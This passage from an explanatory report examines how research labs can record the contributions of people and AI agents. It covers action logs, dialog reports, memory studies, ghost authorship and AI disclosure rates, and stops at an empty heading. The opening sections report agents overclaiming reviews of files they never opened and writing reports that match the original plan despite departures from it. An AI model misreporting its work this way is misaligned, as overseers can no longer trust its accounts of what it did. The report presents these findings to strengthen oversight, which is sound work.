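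Some of this is harmless. A good summary leaves out most of the files an agent opened, and the study matched each statement to at most one action, so "I ran all the tests" counted once however many commands it took. But the reports were no fuller or thinner in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader couldn't use a thin report as a warning. Also, the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. This is a problem for a contribution record, because an overseer most needs to know about the departures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how many statements were false, because the model they used to judge this was much more lenient than a person was.

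An agent's report of its own checks can also be misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report in which the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Having another model summarise the logs doesn't fully solve this. Bhave and colleagues found that AI-written summaries of their session logs "abbreviated or obscured" how the agent had made its decisions.

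The remedy is to have separate software record what the agent does. In K-Dense BYOK, the application logs every action as it happens and the files it read or changed, and the agent has no tool for writing to this log. The application labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if it detected the link directly, "inferred" if another action might have caused the change, and "declared" if only the agent reported it. In the deception project, a log like this could show whether the instance that reviewed the scoring script ever opened the researcher's definition of deception. If it never did, it can't have compared the script with the definition, though opening the definition wouldn't prove that it compared them carefully.

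Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that makes the software, which is still in beta. Their published comparison with two rival products didn't test the log, and the log doesn't yet record which versions of other software the agent used. A lab worried about tampering should copy such a log to a machine the agent can't reach.

### Dialog reports

A decision entry covers one choice. The dialog report that Eigner and colleagues propose covers a whole collaboration, and shows where the person and the AI changed each other's course. Someone produces it from the saved conversation at the end of the project, in five steps:

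1. The person chooses the audience, how to present attribution, what must stay private, and how bluntly to describe the AI's mistakes. These choices affect the presentation but not the facts about who contributed what.
2. The report numbers every turn of the conversation that carries content. It quotes the person's words exactly, in the original language, so that a reader can compare them with the log.
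3. It counts corrections, meaning turns that changed the next technical step, the scope or an acceptance condition. It counts them in both directions. Suppose the researcher writes in turn 14, "Count true answers that mislead, too," and the agent rewrites the scoring script. That is a correction from the person to the AI. If the agent points out in turn 21 that some benchmark questions are duplicates, and the researcher drops them, that is a correction from the AI to the person. Changes of language or format have a separate count, and zero is an acceptable total.
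4. It picks out the turning points, after which the next answer would have been different. Each has the decisive quotation, one column for what the person contributed and another for what the AI contributed, and a note on what the AI could have done better. For turn 14, the first column would say that the researcher noticed a gap in the scoring, and the second that the agent rewrote the script to close it.
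5. It states the rule used for counting and gives both totals where an item is borderline. If the agent suggests a second benchmark and the researcher replies "fine", one reader might count a correction and another might not, so the report would say "five or six". The person then confirms how the report treats these items.

The report gives no overall figure for AI's share of the work. Its counts also need some care, because they depend on how each researcher works. A researcher may have few corrections to make after writing a thorough brief, or may make few because they aren't paying attention.

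Eigner and colleagues did not run the dialog report on their own worked example. They say only that it would have recorded that the AI proposed the two claims, and that the human accepted them and chose between two readings of one. Their paper therefore doesn't show how long a report takes to produce or whether two people would get the same counts.

A dialog report based on the conversation alone would also miss the exclusion rule, which neither side mentioned. The method allows a turning point to come from a "microdecision", a small choice the model makes without asking. To find one, whoever prepares the report has to read the log of the agent's actions as well as the chat.

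### Four ways to store the evidence

Scientists sometimes publish a research object, which packages a result with the data, code and other material that others need to inspect it. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, propose doing the same for the use of AI. Their package contains the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and outputs, the edits people made afterwards, and a short summary card. They demonstrated it on one well-defined task, using a model to turn people's reading notes into the related-work section of a paper. They acknowledge that people often use AI for more exploratory work, which is harder to package. For the deception project, the package would include the script containing the exclusion rule, but nothing would draw a reader's attention to that line.

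Spinellis (2026), in *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, proposes a lighter method. Developers add a few standard lines to each commit message that name the tool and model, summarise the task, quote the prompts, and give the AI's role, such as design, analysis or bug-fixing. Teams that want short messages can store these lines separately as Git notes. This keeps the evidence next to the code it explains, so a researcher who found the exclusion rule could see which prompt had led to it, and might learn that the prompt was only "summarise the results". The method doesn't cover decisions that change no code, and Spinellis expects people to often omit the AI's reasoning, which is an optional field.

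*LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) describes another option, software that scores a conversation out of 100 on indicators such as human direction and auditability. It also assigns a label from A, for minimal AI assistance, to D, for mostly AI, or E if there is too little evidence. In a trial on 19 conversations from engineering students, the software labelled 14 "co-produced" and none mostly AI. A language model estimates the scores, and nobody has compared them with human ratings. The software also has no access to deleted messages, work in other tools or offline edits. One single-prompt conversation scored 100 for human direction, but 10 for auditability and 0 for how well the final output could be traced, so the 100 would be of little use to an overseer.

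Some researchers keep the reasoning behind their work in text files. One alignment researcher had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, do most of the work on a small experiment in about a day, with roughly two hours of human input. The agent condenses its conversation when it runs out of room, and loses detail each time. The researcher had it log every substantive discussion in one file and keep a shorter summary up to date in another, so that a new session could continue the work without making up what had happened earlier. Files like these can preserve reasons that a commit label would leave out, but they share the weaknesses of the agent's other reports because the agent writes them. The agent also doesn't always follow them. In this experiment it began to build a different kind of evaluation from the one in its notes, and the researcher had to step in.

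### Ideas that grow, and conversations nobody saved

An idea that develops over thirty turns of conversation has no single author or date. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that records the origin of each step instead. At the end of a session, it goes through the conversation and logs decisions, rejected alternatives and dead ends, marking each as coming from the user, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the user. Observations that are still too vague to classify go into a holding area until there is more evidence.

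The training method in the deception project might then have three entries. The agent suggested rewarding consistent answers, the researcher limited this to questions where the user has something to lose, and the agent turned it into a formula. "Both" is a fair label for the result, and the entries show who contributed what. The tool doesn't upgrade an AI suggestion until the researcher explicitly confirms it. A lab should store that confirmation in a separate field so that the origin label doesn't change.

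No tool can log a conversation in a corridor or on somebody's private chatbot account. The best substitute is a note made the same day and marked as coming from memory, since people often misremember who had an idea. If a project began without logging, Barnes suggests that the team say so and record when it started using agents. The first commit that names an agent as its author shows that the team was using it by that date, and the AI company may still have the old chats.

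A rule about saving conversations is easy to break. Krebs's *User contributions* is a public log of what he contributed to a paper he is writing with AI at the German Aerospace Center. Each entry has a type, such as a correction or a structural decision, and lists the files it affected. The project required transcripts from the start, but nobody saved one until Krebs asked the model to. He had to reconstruct the log's first entries in one batch from the code history, a logbook and the conversation. A script that saves every session automatically would have prevented this.

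### Too much to read, and some of it private

Researchers disagree about how much to keep. Barnes wants the full transcript of prompts, since it may be the only way to assess what the AI did. Barba calls documenting every prompt "both unmanageable and mistaken", because a long session is mostly false starts. She would keep the decisions, the tests and the reasons, but not the conversation.

She is right that nobody will read the whole raw log. But the exclusion rule would never have appeared in a file of decisions, because no person knew a decision had been made. The researcher found it because the raw log still existed. It makes sense to keep both, and to read the raw log only when something in the shorter record doesn't make sense. Bhave and colleagues limit the storage by keeping recent logs in full and compressing older ones. Binkyte and colleagues would leave out exploratory use that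 didn't affect the reported results. That saves more space but is riskier, because somebody has to judge what had no effect and could easily discard rejected benchmarks.

Logs can also contain material that a lab shouldn't publish, such as personal data, working jailbreaks or the questions in a hidden benchmark. Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving different readers different amounts of detail. A reviewer might get the settings and file fingerprints, while a trusted auditor gets the logs with sensitive passages removed. If the lab replaces each removed passage with its fingerprint, an auditor who later sees the original can confirm that nobody has altered it. The lab has to create the fingerprints at the time of the work, since it could otherwise edit a log before fingerprinting it. Numbering the entries consecutively also helps, because a missing number shows that somebody has removed an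 entry.

### Prompts written for the record

Once people know that someone will read their prompts, they may start writing them for that reader. A researcher could get an idea from a private chatbot, then type it into the lab's system as an instruction. Every entry in the log would be accurate, but the idea would appear to be the researcher's own, with the agent only carrying it out.

Binkyte and colleagues point out that admitting to AI help can make others think less of a researcher's competence, which encourages under-reporting. Scoring work for human direction gives researchers another reason to under-report. Bousmah used his own framework to assess how he wrote his paper with ChatGPT, and got 94 out of 100 for human direction and 96 for initiative. He may well have had the idea himself, as he says, but an author's assessment of his own conversation can't establish that. Even an honest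 log can cover the human's contributions more fully than the AI's. Krebs lists his own contributions in detail and rates how much each one mattered, but the matching list for the AI was still "forthcoming".

A lab can't prevent this completely. It can keep the record out of decisions about pay and promotion, so that people lose nothing by writing "model". It can also limit entries to what a log can prove, such as "first appears in the researcher's message of 3 May" rather than "conceived by the researcher". An overseer who treats a "human" label only as a claim about the log will be harder to mislead.

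### What a small team can keep

A team of two or three people can do most of this without special software, using a dated file containing the question and the acceptance conditions, a DECISIONS.md file, a folder where every agent session is saved automatically, and a commit hook that prompts the committer to name the model, if any, that wrote the change. An agent can draft the decision entries, but a person has to read and correct them because, as Barba warns, a record that a researcher accepts without thinking it through doesn't capture anything the researcher knows.

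The team should also set aside half an hour before it reports a result. One person counts the runs, questions and answers that went into the analysis and how many of each came out, then searches the code for lines that drop or cap anything. They write an entry for each of those lines that nobody had approved. If the team has no time for this, it should at least save the session logs so that it can write the entries from them later.

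## How well people remember and report who did what

When a lab has no log of a decision, it has to ask the people involved. Journals do the same when they collect contribution statements, and so do most institutions that require researchers to disclose their use of AI. These answers are useful only if people remember where an idea came from and are willing to say so.

### Remembering the source a week later

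Source memory is memory of where, when and how a person came by something. A researcher can remember that a project used a particular benchmark but be wrong about who suggested it. According to the leading theory, people work out the source from details they remember, such as what they saw, where they were and how hard they had to think. If those clues are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the idea feels. In experiments, people who had brainstormed together sometimes claimed each other's ideas without realising it.

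People may find it especially easy to claim a chatbot's suggestions as their own, because the suggestions fit the task, read smoothly and go straight into the user's document. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this on 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each person entered five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, using one to three keywords per idea. They had to think of the ideas alone for half of the problems and copy them from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for the rest, and they could only trim what they pasted. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot.

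About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones, without the original keywords, and said whether they remembered working on each. If they did, they also said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Only 18 people guessed at the start of this second session that it would involve remembering their earlier ideas or solutions, so few could have prepared for it.

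The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues summarise the results for ideas as changes in odds. Compared with people who did everything themselves, the odds of naming the right source were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower the other way round. These figures are easy to misread. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 92.4% means odds of 92.4 / 7.6, or about 12.2 to 1. Odds that are 95% lower are about 0.61 to 1, and the matching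 probability is

0.61 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 38%.

People's accuracy in recalling who had an idea fell from 92% to 38% when the idea was the chatbot's but they had written the sentence themselves. There were only two possible answers, so this was worse than guessing, and they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own the other 62% of the time. When the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited it with 36% of their own ideas. They seem to have judged who had the idea partly by who wrote the sentence.

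The researchers used a second model to separate remembering from guessing. Among the items people recognised, they remembered the source of the idea about 39% of the time and the source of the sentence about 62% of the time. When they guessed, they credited themselves with the idea 57% of the time and the AI with the sentence 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people feel an idea is their own, particularly after working on it, while a fluent sentence sounds like a chatbot. Sentences were also easier to attribute because people could see them during the test and look for clues in the style.

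People's average tendency to credit themselves doesn't fully explain the worst result. Someone who remembered nothing and credited the chatbot at the average rate would correctly identify 43% of its ideas. People who had written the sentence themselves identified only 38%, so they must have credited themselves more often than average.

Participants showed little awareness of their errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about the idea's source was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up the chatbot's idea, although their accuracy was 55 percentage points lower in the second case. In the two mixed conditions, they were not significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also said they remembered working on 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had worked on.

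### From keywords to months of research

A record rebuilt from memory may therefore understate the model's part in coming up with ideas. If the four conditions in the experiment were equally common, the chatbot would supply 20 of each person's 40 ideas. If people also recognised all 40, then at the accuracy rates in the table they would credit the chatbot with about 16 ideas, about four of which were actually their own, and claim eight of the chatbot's ideas for themselves.

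Whether people wrongly credit themselves or the AI depends on who writes up the work. In the invented deception project, the agent proposed a benchmark and the researcher accepted it. If the researcher wrote the paragraph defending that choice, they might well remember the benchmark as their own idea. If an agent wrote the whole report, the researcher might credit the agent with ideas they had given it. An overseer who gives extra scrutiny to components the model conceived would miss one because of the first error, but the second would only cause some unnecessary checking.

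Research differs from this experiment in ways that should help memory. A researcher may think about a training method for months, argue about it with colleagues and present it at meetings, which leaves far more clues than typing three keywords about ocean plastic. The participants also produced 40 ideas in one session and had no particular reason to care who thought of each one.

Other differences from the experiment probably make people's memory less reliable. Labs may ask about a decision after a year rather than a week. Ideas change as people and models work on them, so there may be no single moment to remember. Mixed work, which caused the most errors, is normal in research that uses agents. In the experiment, a person made every final choice, whereas an agent can make choices that nobody sees. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less in that case, but they tested neither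 that nor coding.

These findings suggest that researchers will usually remember who thought of a project's main method, but will be much less reliable about who made the dozens of small choices around it, such as a threshold or the wording of a prompt. Those choices are more like the experiment's 40 keywords than the main method is, and some of them can change a result. The participants couldn't consult their chat histories, so the findings apply only when people lack records such as the live logs discussed earlier.

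### Filling in the same form twice

Journal editors had reason to doubt contribution statements long before researchers used chatbots. The *Croatian Medical Journal* tested how reliable these statements were, using 201 articles submitted by 919 authors in 2001 and 2002. The corresponding author of each article, who deals with the journal for the team, ticked each author's contributions on a list of 11. Four to six weeks later, the journal sent every author a blank copy of the list to mark their own contributions.

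About 70% of the corresponding authors changed at least one of their 11 answers about their own work. Even if each answer had only an independent one-in-ten chance of changing, 69% of people would change at least one. Still, about a fifth gave different answers about whether they had drafted the article, which is hard to forget within weeks. The study's researchers thought authors were more likely to have adjusted their answers to look good than to have forgotten what they did.

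Corresponding authors changed their answers about conception and design least often, with only 8 of 201 doing so. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the answers were accurate. Someone who believes that a chatbot's idea was their own will probably say so both times. The form also had a single box for conceiving and designing a study, so an author could tick it both times while thinking of different work.

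Corresponding authors and their co-authors also disagreed about what the co-authors had done. Their accounts differed in at least one answer for 69% of the 718 co-authors. 40% of the co-authors met ICMJE's criteria for authorship by their own accounts, compared with 28% by the corresponding authors' accounts.

When two people disagree about who did what, an editor can see that there is a question to settle, but a researcher who works alone with a model has no colleague to contradict them. Zindulka and colleagues similarly point out that a human collaborator may keep notes or remember their own contribution, while a chatbot user has only the system's records to rely on.

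### How the form changes the answer

The same journal also ran a randomised trial of three forms with 1,462 authors. One form asked authors to describe their contributions in their own words, another listed 11 contributions to tick, and the third explained ICMJE's criteria and how many contributions each one required. *Author contributions to ecological publications*, a survey of authors in ecology, reports that in this trial 63% of authors failed to meet the criteria on the tick-box form, compared with 55% of those who answered in their own words and 19% of those whose form explained the criteria.

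Because the journal assigned the forms at random, the three groups had probably done much the same work. The explanations may have reminded some authors of things they had done. They also showed everyone which answers would qualify them as authors, and the ecology survey's authors think this probably pushed people towards answers that would satisfy the editors. The trial can't separate these effects because nobody had an independent account of who did what.

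An earlier comparison of published articles, *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004), found a similar spread between journals with different disclosure policies. Judging by the published contributions, at least one author did not meet the authorship criteria in 60% of articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 21% in the *BMJ* and 4% in *JAMA*. This is weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure forms, because the journals may also attract different kinds of authors.

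A lab could easily make the same mistake. If its form requires a second review of every component a model proposed, researchers will know they can save a week by attributing a component to a person instead.

Even an accurate contribution statement may leave out the information a reader most wants. Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors and compared contribution statements with author order on more than 12,000 articles. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports that the statements showed what type of work each person did, but little about how much they did or how important it was to the project. Only a minority of respondents found the statements more useful than the order of the names. The missing information about importance is the bigger problem for an overseer, who can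 manage without knowing how much effort someone made.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

People tend to overestimate their own share of joint work. The largest set of such estimates comes from two Canadian fellowship programmes, which required applicants to state their percentage share of the work on each of their publications. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analysed 46,910 of these claims. On papers with two authors, applicants who were first authors claimed 79% on average and those who were second authors claimed 49%, for a total of 128%. On papers with three authors, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%, for a total of 155%.

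The applicants were competing for money, and they answered in confidence, so their co-authors were unlikely to see the figures. They may also have been unusually productive members of their teams, in which case some of the excess is real. The averages for first and second authors mostly come from different papers, so they don't show two people disagreeing about the same paper.

Overclaiming also occurs when there is nothing to gain. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley studied academic authors and MBA students and found that overclaiming increased with group size. The 699 students estimated their own percentage of their study group's work, with no reward for claiming too much (Medical Xpress, 2016). In some groups of eight or more, the claims added up to over 140% (Chicago Booth Review, *CBR Briefing #40*). Schroeder and colleagues think this is partly because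 people pay more attention to their own work than to other people's, and in a larger group there is more to overlook.

Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) separated honest overestimation from exaggeration in an online experiment with teams of two. Some participants had an incentive to report truthfully what they believed they had contributed, and others to exaggerate it. Men and women overestimated equally when they had an incentive to be truthful, but men exaggerated more than women when they had an incentive to exaggerate. A lab that removes the rewards for claiming credit can therefore expect less exaggeration, but honest overestimation will remain.

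Co-authors' claimed shares of a paper can add up to more than 100% without anyone misremembering. The mathematician Tanya Khovanova asked several sets of friends about their joint papers, and in one pair she describes in *Authors' Contributions Conjecture* (2009), each claimed 80%. One said she had suggested the breakthrough idea and her co-author "just typed everything". He said he had done all the work and she had just suggested a good idea. They agreed almost entirely about who did what but disagreed about how much the idea was worth. They would have little to dispute in a record that labelled the idea and the work separately, but no record could settle the idea's worth.

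None of the participants in these studies worked with an agent. But if inattention is the main cause of the problem, agents should make it worse, because a researcher sees very little of what an agent does overnight. The agent also won't object if the researcher underestimates its contribution.

### Knowing and not saying

Some people remember using AI and still don't mention it. In the two experiments in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), which had 30 and 96 participants, people did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text that an AI had written for them, but they did not publicly name the AI as an author either. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs.

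Participants were more likely to regard a ghostwriter as the text's owner when they believed the ghostwriter was a person rather than an AI, and the gap between what they felt and what they declared was wider. They were writing personalised text, not reporting research under a disclosure rule, so the experiments can't show how many researchers would do the same. But they do show that the same person can give different answers to "Do you feel this is your work?" and "Who should we name as the author?"

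*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research in which programmers' sense of ownership, and their willingness to disclose that they had used AI, varied with how independently the system worked. A lab's disclosure habits may therefore not carry over when it moves from chatbots to agents.

A forgotten AI contribution and a deliberately omitted one look the same to an overseer, because the work is recorded as "human" in both cases. Asking at a better time can help someone who would otherwise forget, but it does little about someone who has decided to conceal a contributor.

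### When to ask, and how

A lab that relies on forms should have researchers fill them in on the day of the decision. By the final report, researchers have often rewritten the model's suggestions in their own words, and participants in the memory experiment did worst in that situation. Zindulka and colleagues also point out that institutions keep changing their disclosure rules, so people may have to account for work they did before anyone told them to keep track.

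Filling in forms early also lets people act on the answers. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, introduced an authorship declaration for manuscripts that were still in development. According to *A simple form could prevent authorship issues in Cochrane manuscripts*, the forms raised issues in a third of these manuscripts. They may have prevented six cases of listing an author who had done too little and one of leaving out someone who had done enough. In a research project, if someone reports before training starts that the model chose the benchmark, the team still has time to look at alternatives.

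Questions about who contributed what should ask about ideas and text separately. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of AI-assisted reading and writing, asked participants separate questions about their own contributions to the core ideas, the structure and the wording, and then about the AI's. The researchers averaged the answers into one score for the participant and one for the AI. This suited their purpose, but an overseer would want the separate answers. Most of the items also asked about feelings, as in "I feel I contributed to the core ideas", whereas an overseer would want to ask what happened.

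For the benchmark in the deception project, a form could ask:

1. Which benchmarks did the model suggest, and which did a person suggest?
2. Who first suggested the one you used: the model, a person, both together, or don't know?
3. Where is the earliest record of that suggestion? Give a link, or write "from memory".
4. What did you change before you accepted it?

The first question puts the model's suggestions before the researcher's own because Schroeder and colleagues found that people claimed less for themselves if they first estimated what the others had contributed, or even just listed the others' names (Chicago Booth, *Why teams overinflate their contributions*). "Don't know" is an option because participants in the memory experiment had to choose between "on my own" and "with AI support", and readers of a record can't tell a forced guess from a memory. None of the questions asks for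 a percentage or indicates which answers will lead to more checking. If several people took part, each should answer alone before they compare answers, and the record should keep any disagreement.

Nobody seems to have tested whether asking about a model's contributions first works as well as asking about colleagues' contributions first. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that few studies of AI-assisted writing have measured both what people believe they contributed and what they actually did. A lab with good logs could easily measure both by having researchers fill in the form from memory for a sample of decisions, then comparing their answers with the logs. The error rate would give the lab some idea of how far to trust forms about unlogged decisions.

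## What ghost authorship shows about hidden contributors

A lab can check people's answers against its logs because the two were made separately. Medical researchers earlier used the same idea to look for contributors whom drug companies had left unnamed in published trials. Ghost authorship means failing to name someone who contributed substantially to a publication. It often accompanies guest authorship, in which someone who contributed little is listed as an author.

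### Company statisticians in 44 drug trials

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, compared each trial's protocol, the plan that researchers submit to an ethics committee before they start, with the article that reported the results. The team began with 274 protocols that two Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of these trials, 172 were not started, not completed or not published. Companies had initiated 44 of the other 102.

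The team looked for the people who had written each protocol, analysed the trial's data or drafted the article. If any of them did not appear among the authors, in a named study group or writing committee, or in the acknowledgements, the team counted the trial as having a ghost author. By this definition, 33 of the 44 trials had ghost authors (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 87%). When the team also counted people whom the article thanked for work that could have made them authors, the figure rose to 40 trials (91%, with an interval of 78% to 98%).

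In 31 trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. Only three of the 44 articles had a statistician among the authors, although the analysis of a large trial mostly determines what its authors can conclude. No protocol included a role in data analysis for the clinicians who ran the trial. Gøtzsche and colleagues found only three trials in which clinicians had helped the company decide which data to exclude. Five protocols named their writer, who was a company employee in each case. None of these five employees appeared in the article, even though one protocol included a promise that its author would be listed.

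The evidence is stronger for some trials than for others. In 26 protocols, the company said it would do the analysis or write the report, so at least seven of the 33 trials with ghosts had no such statement. Gøtzsche and colleagues think the company probably did this work in every trial, since it collected the data and had to report the results to the Danish drug regulator. They accept that a named author who worked for the company might sometimes have done the analysis, but think this unlikely. On the other hand, they had little information about anyone except statisticians, so they probably missed some ghosts.

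### Who counts as a ghost

*Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (Wager, 2007), a commentary published on the same day, defines a ghost more loosely, as a contributor who was not listed as an author. That definition would also include people thanked in the acknowledgements, making the rate 91% rather than the 75% she reports. For someone deciding what to check, an acknowledgement is nearly as good as authorship, because it shows who did the work.

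People also disagree about who deserves to be an author. The European Medical Writers Association says that writers who join a project only to prepare the article usually don't qualify, but the article should acknowledge them. Wager cites a study in which 62% of 66 British academics disagreed with at least one part of ICMJE's authorship criteria. She suggests that journals list what each person did and let readers judge who deserves the title. An editor could then notice if nobody on the list had analysed the data.

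Surveys that ask authors about ghost authorship find far less of it. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite one survey that found ghost authors in 13% of 809 articles from six medical journals, and another that found them in 11% of 362 Cochrane reviews. *Ghostwriters in the scientific world* (Yadav and Rawal, 2018) cites a review of six surveys in which the rate of possible ghostwriting ranged from 0.9% to 24.1%.

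Differences in definition explain little of the gap between 13% and 75%, since Gøtzsche and colleagues say their criteria resembled those of the two surveys. The choice of articles could explain a lot of it. The 809 articles included editorials, reviews and opinion pieces, and the typical ghost of a Cochrane review was a member of its editorial team. If 17% of the articles in a survey were company trials, 75% of those trials had ghosts, and no other article did, the survey would find ghosts in only 13% of articles even if every author answered honestly. The 17% is invented, but the example shows that the gap doesn't prove authors lied.

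The method probably matters as well. In the survey of 809 articles, 31% of authors didn't respond, and those who did may have been reluctant to admit leaving someone out. To measure this effect, researchers would have to read each article's protocol and also survey its authors. Gøtzsche and colleagues read protocols but report no such survey.

Even so, comparing documents can reveal omissions that a survey can't. If an author leaves the statistician out of a declaration, readers can't tell from the declaration alone. They can sometimes tell from the protocol, because the company wrote it for a different reader, before there were any results to present, and the ethics committee had a copy. But Wager points out that protocols may miss unexpected contributions and changes of staff after the trial begins.

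A lab's session logs are better than a protocol for comparing with the final report, because they cover the whole project. Comparing an agent's plan with its own final report would work poorly, because the report can match the plan even where the agent departed from it. It also helps to start from the work that somebody must have done. For example, someone decided which of the deception project's runs to include in the average, but the final report does not identify who.

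### When a sponsor manages the research

A company can hide its own role in a study as well as a statistician's name. In *Ghost Management*, Sismondo (2007) uses the title phrase for cases in which drug companies and their agents control or shape several stages of the research, analysis, writing and publication, while academics appear as the authors. One example is Merck's "Advantage" trial of the painkiller Vioxx. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, told *The New York Times* that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial. He said the company approached him after it ended and sent him a paper to edit. The published article left out some participants' deaths.

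Sismondo's best evidence of how common this is comes from a document that came out through a lawsuit. It lists 85 manuscripts about the antidepressant sertraline that an agency was coordinating for its manufacturer, Pfizer. For some of them, the agency had yet to choose authors. Sismondo compared the 85 with the number of articles on sertraline in a medical database for 1998 to 2000, and estimated that the agency had managed between 18% and 40% of them. The estimate is rough, because he counted all 85 manuscripts although journals published most, but not all, of them in that period, and the 40% figure is right only if all 85 had the drug's name in the title. But the estimate also leaves out anything Pfizer managed through other agencies.

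David Healy and Dinah Cattell studied the articles from this list and found that they were uniformly positive about the drug and under-reported its side effects. A reader of any single article could not have seen this pattern, even with a complete list of its contributors, because some of the most important decisions were about which articles to write. A lab in which one model proposes hundreds of experiments has a similar problem, which is another reason to save the proposals that nobody takes up.

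Readers may take a well-known academic's signature to mean that someone independent has examined the work. In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) point out that guest authors often can't see how a company has manipulated a trial, since detecting the manipulation may require the original data and the protocol. If a reader later questions the result, the guest author can't explain it, and the person who could is unnamed. Gøtzsche and colleagues add that an unnamed statistician loses the chance to comment on the final paper, and so may be unable to correct a misleading account of the analysis.

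Stern and Lemmens argue that courts should treat guest authorship as fraud, because journals, universities and medical regulators have not imposed effective penalties. In their oldest example, from the 1920s, employees of the Hartford company wrote an article praising its method of moulding glass, and the president of a glassworkers' union agreed to appear as the author. Hartford used the article to help obtain a patent, and an appeals court later quoted it as evidence that the method was new and useful. The article's argument would have been the same under the employees' names, but the court would have had a reason to look for other evidence.

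### How many researchers disclose AI use

Many journals now ask authors whether they used AI, and few authors say they did. BMJ Group made the question compulsory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals. Earlier studies had estimated that between 28% and 76% of researchers used AI. Part of this gap may be harmless, because a researcher who uses a chatbot for some work may not have used it for a particular manuscript.

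The JAMA Network journals have asked a similar question since August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that 2.7% of manuscripts submitted up to May 2025 disclosed AI use. The team's later research letter covers more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted up to October 2025. According to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), 3.3% of these disclosed AI use, with the rate rising from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. Roy Perlis told the outlet that AI use is "absolutely underreported". The BMJ team thinks some authors may deliberately leave out their AI use and others may not know what they have to disclose.

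The disclosures are mostly about writing. In an earlier abstract of the BMJ study, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, 87% of the authors who disclosed AI use said it had improved their writing. Only 44 of the 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use for collecting or analysing data, and 15 for writing code. The uses MedPage Today lists for the JAMA Network journals include data analysis, but not proposing a hypothesis or designing a study.

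Other fields have very different rates. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counts statements that AI helped with an article's text. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for any use of AI in producing economics working papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, studied the computer science conferences EMNLP and ICLR.

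| Manuscripts | Period | Disclosed AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | August 2023 to October 2025 | 3.3% | MedPage Today |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| Engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* |
| Economics working papers | July to October 2026 | About 20% | Fourie |
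| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 conference | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

These figures come from different years, and researchers in some fields probably use AI more than those in others. Disclosure rates also depend on how the publisher asks. The engineering disclosures came mostly from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. A low rate may therefore mean that nobody asked clearly, and the answers may be uninformative even where the rate is high.

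Mohapatra and Pruthi found 95 ICLR submissions with an identical statement that a language model helped only with the wording and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Shared authors did not explain the repetition, and a text detector classified the statement as AI-generated. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but authors who paste in a stock denial may not have thought about whether it fits their project, so an overseer learns little from it.

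Researchers seem to think it matters more to disclose AI's help with ideas than with wording. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for various tasks, from 1 to 5. Proposing a hypothesis averaged 3.54, while editing a paper for readability averaged below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mention editing. AI may do more editing than hypothesising, or authors may be more willing to admit to using it for editing.

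### What text detectors miss

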